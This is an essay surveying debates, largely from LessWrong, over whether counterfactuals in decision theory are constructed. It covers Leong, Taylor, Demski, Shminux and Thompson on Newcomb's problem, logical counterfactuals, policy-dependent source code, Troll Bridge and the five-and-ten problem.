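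Leong did not think this circularity was fatal. Following an argument of Yudkowsky's, he held that all justification either goes in a circle or stops at something unjustified, and that a circle may be the better of the two. He compared his view with Kant's, that space and time are frames the mind imposes on experience. Kant thought we know these frames prior to any experience, which became awkward when Einstein's physics revised them. Leong's starting assumptions, by contrast, are open to revision. But he admitted that after writing the post he had trouble saying how it helped anyone produce a concrete theory.

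The test is less empty than step 6 makes it sound, because a construction can fail by its own standard. Suppose a causal decision theorist will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor hasn't examined anybody yet. By causal reasoning, becoming a committed one-boxer now will cause the predictor to put in the million, so the agent should want to become one. Asking "How would agents like me do?" can therefore give an answer that the agent didn't put in. The example doesn't prove that one-boxing is right after the boxes are filled, and causal decision theorists don't accept that it is. Passing the test is still weak evidence, since many strange sets of worlds would also pass by their own standards.

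### Is the circle special, and is it vicious?

One reader of the 2021 post objected that nobody accepts "you owe me £1000 because you owe me £1000". If we reject most circular arguments, something must distinguish the good ones, and that feature may provide all of their justification. When the objection came up again the following year, Leong replied that he had never said all circular arguments were valid. This is true, but it doesn't explain what distinguishes the good ones, and Leong had already written that he had almost no idea how to handle circular justification in general.

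The reader also objected to step 6, arguing that an agent shouldn't assume its own set of possible worlds is the best one. It should believe experts, who know more and so have a better idea of what is possible. This is a good reply when the agent is uncertain about the world outside itself, and it lets the agent escape the circle just by learning. But it doesn't help an agent that knows its own code, because the more that agent learns, the fewer alternatives it has to compare.

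Other critics objected to how Leong's argument starts. He rejected the philosopher David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours, and inferred that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. A commenter pointed out that this skips an intermediate position, that there are no other concrete worlds but it is still a fact that things could have happened differently. Leong asked what these other possibilities are, if not Lewis's worlds, and thought that the question led back to construction. The critic is right that the inference fails as it stands, since many philosophers accept real possibilities without accepting Lewis's worlds. But such possibilities would not settle what follows if a fixed program gave a different output, because that was never possible.

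Another commenter thought this was nothing unusual, since any claim depends on standards for judging claims, and those standards need justifying in turn. Leong suspected that counterfactuals were a worse case than others, because we can explain what a chair is without relying on chairs, but it is very hard to explain anything, including counterfactuals, without saying what would happen if something were so.

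The most technical objection was that Pearl had already solved the problem. One participant tried to explain counterfactuals plainly enough that everyone would see there was no circularity. On this account, a causal model is a short program with random inputs. One line might decide whether the sprinkler comes on, and a later line whether the grass is wet. To find out whether the grass would have been wet without the sprinkler, you run the program alongside a copy with the same random inputs but with the sprinkler line replaced by "off". You then keep only the runs in which the sprinkler came on in the original, and look at the grass in the copy.

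Leong replied that even "prediction" and "intervention" seem to involve imagining things that don't happen, and that the standard causal models give the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. The first reply is weak, because a computer can run both programs without imagining anything. The second is better, although a causal decision theorist would deny that the answer is wrong. Pearl's method computes a counterfactual from a given model, but people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which model to use. In one model the forecast is already fixed when the agent chooses, and in another the forecast and the choice are both outputs of the same function. Running either program won't tell us which model to use, just as the juror's diagram didn't show whether the brawl led to the gang or the gang to the brawl.

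### Can selection replace imagination?

Much of this debate took place in the comments on a prize announcement. In January 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from the inside, partly because he found working on it alone "kind of lonely". He judged the entries himself and in April gave the prize to tailcalled (2022) for *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a reply to Leong's 2021 post.

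On tailcalled's view, we make up counterfactuals but not causality. The universe began in an orderly, low-entropy state and has evolved forward under regular laws. If it had started from its final state and run backward, something would have had to pick out one of the very rare final states that lead back to an orderly beginning. A history drawn at random from all those that obey the laws would almost certainly not show entropy rising steadily, as ours does. So the best explanation is that earlier states really do produce later ones. A counterfactual is then an altered copy of this process, which people use as a convenient way to ask questions about the original.

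Next, tailcalled tries to justify causal reasoning with fewer counterfactuals. Suppose a programmer about to deploy an AI regards the future of the world as a function f of the AI's code. Two candidate programs behave identically, except that one follows causal decision theory in some situations where the other doesn't. Causal decision theory picks the action with the best expected effects, so the programmer should expect better results from the program that follows it more often. The proof assumes that the code affects the world only through its outputs, that computation is unlimited, and that the programmer cares only about consequences. tailcalled grants that none of these assumptions is realistic, and that the first fails if, for example, the code is also in a public repository where others can read it and predict the AI.

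The dispute about Newcomb's problem is entirely about that exception, so the proof supports causal reasoning only where the rival theories mostly agree. In a comment on the essay, Martín Soto also objected to the statement that one program will "outperform" the other. Soto argued that we already need a decision theory to decide whether one decision theory outperforms another, so the argument is circular after all. Soto is right about the programmer, who compares two deployments of which at most one will happen.

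Evolution is harder to dismiss in this way because it doesn't rely on imagined alternatives. It produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some leave more descendants than others. The number of descendants is a fact about the actual world. According to tailcalled, we can therefore replace the claim that agents do better by reasoning causally with the observation that agents who reason causally have become more common. But tailcalled admits that some circularity may return when we say that these agents multiplied *because* of how they reasoned.

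Even without the "because", judging counterfactuals by counting survivors gives different answers in different environments. Our ancestors rarely met anyone who could predict them almost perfectly. In a population that met Newcomb's predictor every day, one-boxers would get much richer than two-boxers. If richer agents had more descendants, selection would favor those who imagined the prediction changing with their choice. A causal decision theorist can reply that this predictor pays people for being irrational. So selection can explain why we have the counterfactuals we do, but we still need an argument that they are the right ones for our situation.

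### What physics leaves open

Even if causality is real, physics alone rarely picks out the counterfactual people mean. In *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* (2023), Soto considers replacing one chunk of atoms with another and continuing to run the laws of physics, as if on a Game of Life board. The result is well defined, but someone who asks how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain doesn't mean a rain cloud appearing out of nowhere and frightening the guests. "What if Mr. Smith had won the election?" is even harder to construct. We could change the final count, the votes, or the voters' brains, but each change would disturb something the speaker wanted to leave alone. Soto thinks the hard part is matching the concepts in people's heads to physical reality, and that the answer may depend on accidents of how human brains developed.

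*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* argues that the world makes some constructions require less information than others. With a short summary of each component in an electrical circuit, an engineer can answer a whole class of questions about what the voltages would be if the components were different. Other sets of questions would require far more information. This standard isn't merely conventional, because the circuit determines how much information an accurate answer needs. But accuracy is easy to check here because an engineer can swap a resistor and measure the result. Counterfactuals about a fixed program's output can't be checked this way, since nobody can change that output.

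Philosophers have a similar dispute about ordinary counterfactuals. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the world at one moment fixes its state at every other. A world that differs from ours today must therefore either differ at every earlier moment too or break the laws somewhere. Lewis kept the past the same and allowed a small "miracle" just before the change. His opponents keep the laws and let the past differ, though perhaps only in microscopic ways. Leong's decision counterfactual, in which a defector "magically" cooperates, fits Lewis's approach, while his raw counterfactual, which revises the past, fits that of Lewis's opponents.

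Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that neither side is right, because people hold different things fixed in different conversations. Suppose we are in New York in early July and somebody says, "If we were at Wimbledon right now, we'd be watching Djokovic." This sounds fine, but if we kept the past fixed up to now, we would have been in New York a second ago and would now be "completely bewildered, if not simply dead". So we tacitly imagine having left earlier. Both sides accept this example and adjust their rules to fit it, but Holguín and Teitel think no adjustment will cover every context without making the debate trivial or too esoteric to matter.

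This supports Leong's view that there are several legitimate constructions. In Newcomb's problem, "If I took both boxes, I'd get an extra thousand" and "If I took both boxes, the million wouldn't be there" can each be true in a suitable conversation. But it gives much less support to anyone who wants to build a decision theory on counterfactuals. Holguín and Teitel warn against tying deep features of reality to counterfactuals and, more tentatively, against tying rational choice to them. A defender could restrict the theory to counterfactuals suited to deliberation. But if "suited to deliberation" just means "leads to the right choice", an agent can't use the theory to work out which choice is right.

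## Is the problem real, or an artifact of how it is framed?

If nobody can say which counterfactuals to use in deliberation, the question may be badly framed. Leong, Taylor, a LessWrong user called Shminux, and defenders of evidential decision theory have each tried to replace it with a better one.

### A fixed world with alternatives added

In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Leong separates two ways of looking at the universe, using the example of a student who could study for an exam or go to the beach. The student believes in determinism, reasons that the result has been fixed since the start of time, and concludes that studying is pointless. In raw reality, which is the world as it is, the result is fixed, but so is whether the student studies, and that partly determines the result. Augmented reality is the same world with constructed alternatives added, and the student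 has a choice only there. The student has combined a fixed result from raw reality with an open choice from augmented reality.

Shminux asked in the comments why anyone needs the augmented view, since we can work out what kind of student passes. Leong answered by imagining two functions that return sets of possible worlds. The raw function returns one world, either "study and pass" or "beach and fail", though we don't know which. The augmented function returns both. A procedure that picks the best member of a set needs the augmented set, because the raw set has only one world and leaves nothing to compare. Studying would be pointless only if every world in the augmented set had the same result.

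This answers the student well, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. For the transparent version with a perfect predictor, Leong's larger set contains one-boxing with $1 million and two-boxing with $1,000. A causal decision theorist would list two-boxing with $1,001,000 instead. Both sets are augmented, so the distinction gives no reason to prefer either.

Leong's reason for the $1,000 is that an alternative should have a consistent past, which here includes a different prediction. To many people this sounds like a choice today changing a prediction made yesterday. Leong replies that "if I made a different choice, the past would be different" is misleading. In raw reality, neither the choice nor the past could be different. In augmented reality, the sentence means only that a version of the speaker who chooses differently belongs to an alternative with a different past. If backward causation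 is defined to include any difference in the past, Leong would concede that it exists but question why that matters.

Jack Thompson's *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* (undated, probably around 2025) makes a similar argument. A deterministic robot called Hal shoots a man called Adam. For Hal not to have killed him, something else would have had to be different, such as a car hitting Hal, its software crashing, or its programming forbidding the shot. Someone planning for either outcome should imagine the most likely of these, but someone judging whether Hal is to blame should imagine Hal deliberately not shooting, which requires different programming. So we can say that if Hal had refused, its programming would have been different, without saying that the refusal would have caused the difference. Similarly, doctors can say that a patient with blackened lungs would have cancer without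 thinking that the color causes it.

Thompson argues that causal decision theory changes the act while holding the past and the laws of physics fixed, and therefore requires a deterministic agent to imagine a contradiction. Schwarz describes the same tension in *Decision-making under determinism*, where he says causal reasoning seems to require holding both fixed because the agent controls neither. But the title of Thompson's essay goes too far, because a causal decision theorist can use Lewis's small miracle to imagine a consistent world whose laws differ slightly from ours. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has even tried to keep both the laws and the initial conditions, though Schwarz is unconvinced in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

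Thompson originally presented functional decision theory as the alternative, on the grounds that it involves imagining a different initial state. A reader, Jesse Clifton, pointed out that it instead involves imagining a mathematical function with a different output. Thompson added a correction, but still thinks that imagining a different initial state is sounder. The difference matters because somebody could have built Hal with different code, whereas the code Hal has could not have given a different output. The essay's position is close to Leong's raw counterfactuals.

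By August 2022 Leong had become less confident. He now traced the confusion to an "ontological shift", a change in one's basic picture of what exists. Before people think about physics, they assume several choices are really available, and "the best possible choice" means the best of those. In a deterministic world only one is available, so they need to find something else to play roughly the same role. There may be no neat replacement, because the old idea doesn't fit the new picture.

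Newcomb's problem places two demands on the replacement. A comparison between options seems fair only if each starts from the same past, with the same money in the box. But the alternatives should also be consistent, so that the prediction matches the choice and each moment follows from the one before. No set of alternatives satisfies both demands. Leong had thought he had conclusively shown that one should one-box by showing that one-boxing needs no backward causation. He now saw that he had never explained why consistency should take priority over comparability. He might once have said that the consistency conditions define the problem, but that answer relied on social convention, which he now considered useful for describing how people build counterfactuals but not how they should. He hoped that studying how evolution produced the two demands would show how to combine them.

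This is a considerable retreat, and I think an accurate one.

The diagnosis explains why no neat theory has appeared, but it does not help someone who has to choose between comparability and consistency.

### A robot that learns its own code

In April 2020 Taylor rejected logical counterfactuals, but accepted that she needed another account of the situation that makes people want them. Her example is a robot that learns that its source code is A. It believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, the robot imagines a world in which A outputs Y. That world is incoherent, because anyone can compute that A outputs X. Taylor doubted that a good theory of such worlds was possible, since anyone who reasons about them for long enough will reach a contradiction.

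Until shortly before then, she had favored counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get at least $10" and pick the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it took X, every conditional beginning "if I take Y" is trivially true because it didn't take Y.

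Taylor noted that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's decision, because agents who know different things disagree about which conditionals are informative. One commenter thought this harmless, since the agent that knows more is more right. But an observer who has already simulated the robot's code knows the most, and for that observer all the conditionals about Y are trivial. Under nonrealism, spurious counterfactuals can also mislead the agent, as in the five-and-ten problem.

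Leong asked whether his view, that social convention partly determines which counterfactuals are valid, counted as nonrealism. Taylor replied that convention determines the meaning of every word, and that the view is realist if the convention gives counterfactuals truth conditions.

Her other proposal, which she had come to prefer, is policy-dependent source code. The same code can't implement two policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y on learning that its code was A, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, perhaps B, and it would never have learned that its code was A. The robot had assumed that it could change its action and still see the same code. Without that assumption, it doesn't have to imagine an impossible world.

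The drawback is that what the robot sees now depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later. If it imagines having code B, it must also imagine programmers who wrote B and something earlier that led them to write it. Taylor accepted this and expected the chain of differences to end somewhere, perhaps in different initial conditions or random events.

She also agreed with a reader that the proposal doesn't determine what B is. Another commenter suggested that B could be a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as the version of her idea that changes the code least, but warned that adding special cases to a program can be a "stupid" way to build an alternative. Leong's proposal to substitute another function also didn't determine which function to use.

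### Demski's objection

Abram Demski doubted that such alternatives would lead to good decisions. Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between going left and going right. It has learned from long experience that left always pays 10 and right pays 5, and its code makes it go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite that experience. The most probable world containing such a program may be very different from ours. Perhaps repeated choices like this one are extremely rare there, and going right is likely to pay 100. The agent would then go right and get 5.

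Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals have a similar problem, since it is also strange to imagine a known optimizer choosing the worse option. If the agent went right, it would be reasonable to conclude that it wasn't a pure optimizer.

Demski thought this missed the point that the payoffs in a very different world have little to do with the present decision. He imagined a series of agents with built-in exceptions. The Nth goes right if it has had at least N turns and has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. Suppose the worlds that produce these agents vary widely, and 10% of them are much better than anything achievable in ours. By about N = 10, one of the agents should live in one of these better worlds. So whenever the real agent has gone left 90% of the time, going right starts to look excellent, because the agent in the better world would do the same. The real agent goes right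 until its share of left turns falls below 90%, and then the cycle repeats. It never learns to go left reliably, although this should be easy to learn. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

Taylor replied by distinguishing an agent's idea of its utility function from the function that its behavior actually maximizes. If the agent imagines going right on the tenth turn, there are three explanations:

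- going right maximizes the utility function it thinks it has;
- it is really maximizing some other function;
- it isn't a maximizer at all.

A logical counterfactual requires the first explanation, which Taylor considered the strangest of the three. She conceded that the other two might still be strange in a harmful way. She also conceded that her proposal would probably have much in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat a choice as evidence about what sort of agent is choosing. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail on his example.

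His objection survives because what misleads the agent is a change in the payoff, not strangeness. A logical counterfactual that changed only the output of the agent's code would be very strange, but the agent would still get 5 for going right. An alternative with an ordinary history can be more misleading if that history changes the payoff. Taylor can fairly say that nobody has shown how to construct the strange alternative without contradiction. She later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought.

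*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* raises a related worry about alternatives in which the agent has to think incorrectly or glitch. According to the post, people have known about this problem since at least 2006, and its author knows of no method that is sure to avoid it.

### Which agents get which payoffs?

Shminux thinks that people create the problem by supposing that decisions change the world. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) argues that making a decision means learning which possible world one lives in, like a passenger who watches the landscape while turning a fake steering wheel. Shminux solves a decision problem by listing the possible worlds, giving each a probability and a payoff, and seeing which kind of agent does best. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer,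 so there is no need to ask what the one-boxer would have received for taking both boxes.

The method also works on a harder case. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. Let p be the probability of termites. A homeowner who never pays loses $1,000,000p on average. A homeowner who pays whenever the letter comes loses an additional $1,000(1 − p) on average, because they receive the letter only when the house has no termites. Refusing is therefore better.

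A commenter asked how an agent is supposed to construct the worlds on the list. This is easy when the problem specifies what happens to each kind of agent, but real environments often don't. If the agent knows its own code, then "I am a one-boxer" and "I am a two-boxer" are claims about what that code outputs, and one of them is logically false. The commenter used the supposition that 1 + 1 = 3 to show that what follows from such a falsehood depends on which inference comes first. One line of reasoning gives 2 = 1 + 1 = 3. Another replaces each 1 with 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1 = 2, and concludes that 1 + 1 = 2 + 2 = 4.

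Shminux replied that the method was never meant to be a decision theory, only a description of which worlds have which payoffs for a given observer. The commenter, who was looking for an algorithm that makes decisions, concluded that they were interested in different problems. That seems right, since Shminux's lists are useful to someone outside the problem who already knows what happens to each kind of agent. Leong's critics had said that erasure assumed this same position.

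Other commenters attribute the alternatives to the agent's ignorance. On their view, a counterfactual is what a model outputs for an unobserved input, so an agent that can make predictions at all can already handle counterfactuals. An agent that doesn't know what it will do can compare the possibilities its knowledge leaves open, and one that knows too much can use a simpler model. DragonGod's *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* includes a formal version, in which a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if it is consistent with what the agent knows or believes.

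When a critic objected that Taylor was assuming determinism and perfect knowledge of one's own code, she answered that logical counterfactuals are best motivated under those conditions. This is fair, but it also makes the problem much less pressing for humans, who never meet those conditions.

Ignorance doesn't remove the problem altogether, because an agent that is free to suppose something may still not know what would follow from it. A participant in the LessWrong thread *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* asks what we should expect if Fermat's last theorem were false. Presumably 2 + 2 would still be 4, but would there be a particular counterexample, or only some unknown one? Similarly, an agent that imagines defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma might imagine that only its exact copies defect too, that every agent with the same decision theory does, or even that early humans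 defected on one another until they went extinct. These scenarios have very different payoffs, and an agent that hasn't worked out its own choice may be unable to rule out any of them.

### Can an agent manage with conditional probabilities?

A commenter who leans toward evidential decision theory suggested to Leong that everyday counterfactuals have little to do with decisions. Someone who says "If it hadn't suddenly started to rain, I would have been on time" is letting the listener know that they weren't just lost in thought. People share enough of a convention to understand this, as they do with the word "chair", even though nobody can define either precisely. But that convention needn't guide anyone's choices. If the commenter learned that Kennedy had survived, they would conclude that the history books were wrong, which is a different kind of reasoning from imagining that Oswald hadn't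 fired. For decisions, an evidential theorist needs only the first kind, which is about what to expect given that something is true.

Leong agreed with almost all of this, but suspected that the different kinds of counterfactual rest on the same intuitions, perhaps on an inner simulator of situations that aren't real. Even if he is wrong about that, conditional probabilities have their own problems. In the termite case, a homeowner who has received the letter should take paying as evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. An agent can avoid this by considering whole policies before the letter arrives, but Demski noted in his exchange with Taylor that this requires the added complication of something like conditioning on conditionals.

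The usual formula also gives no probabilities conditional on an act the agent is certain not to take. Demski proposed treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by that formula, an idea he associated with the philosopher Alan Hájek. An agent could then have expectations about an act to which it gives probability zero. But the formula would no longer determine those expectations, so something else would have to, and this is very close to needing a rule for counterfactuals.

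Demski also keeps counterfactuals separate from conditionals, even though he is sympathetic to the evidential view. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise somebody can offer it a set of bets on which it is bound to lose. This favors evidential decision theory. But he takes seriously a problem called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. The agent considers what would follow if it could prove that crossing was disastrous. It would then cross only if its reasoning were faulty, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent could prove that crossing is disastrous, crossing would be disastrous, and by Löb's theorem the agent can therefore prove it. It doesn't cross, although a sound reasoner could have crossed safely.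 Demski suggests keeping the two kinds of expectation equal in real situations but not computing one from the other, so that they can differ in some hypothetical ones.

### Options that an agent can prove it will reject

The difficulty is most severe for an agent that reasons by proof about its own code. A commenter on Taylor's proposals showed that an argument like the five-and-ten proof can lead such an agent to refuse any action X. The agent needs to know only that refusing X is worth 0, and the argument uses no information about X itself. It relies on a self-referential sentence G, "if the agent can prove G, then taking X is worth less than 0". The agent can prove G, so it refuses X.

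The chicken rule, which makes an agent defy its own proofs about what it will do, blocks this argument, but the troll punishes an agent that crosses the bridge for that reason. Policy-dependent source code would also block it, because the agent would no longer assume it still had code A while taking X. The agent would then need to know which other program to imagine, and Demski's example shows how bad the result of a wrong choice could be.

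Thompson's *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, written in or after August 2025, proposes using the contradictions to choose between options. If functional decision theory recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing lets us prove anything, including 0 = 1, while supposing that it recommends one-boxing does not. So we could discard every option whose imagined world is "contaminated" by a contradiction and keep the rest. Thompson calls the idea speculative and thinks it probably won't work. One obstacle is that failing to find a proof of consistency doesn't show that there is a contradiction.

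Even a perfect test for contradictions would identify only the option the agent takes. For a program that takes the $5, the world in which it takes the $10 is the one that contains the contradiction. To write a program that takes the $10, a programmer has to give it a way to value options, including those it will turn down, on some basis other than what follows from its own code.
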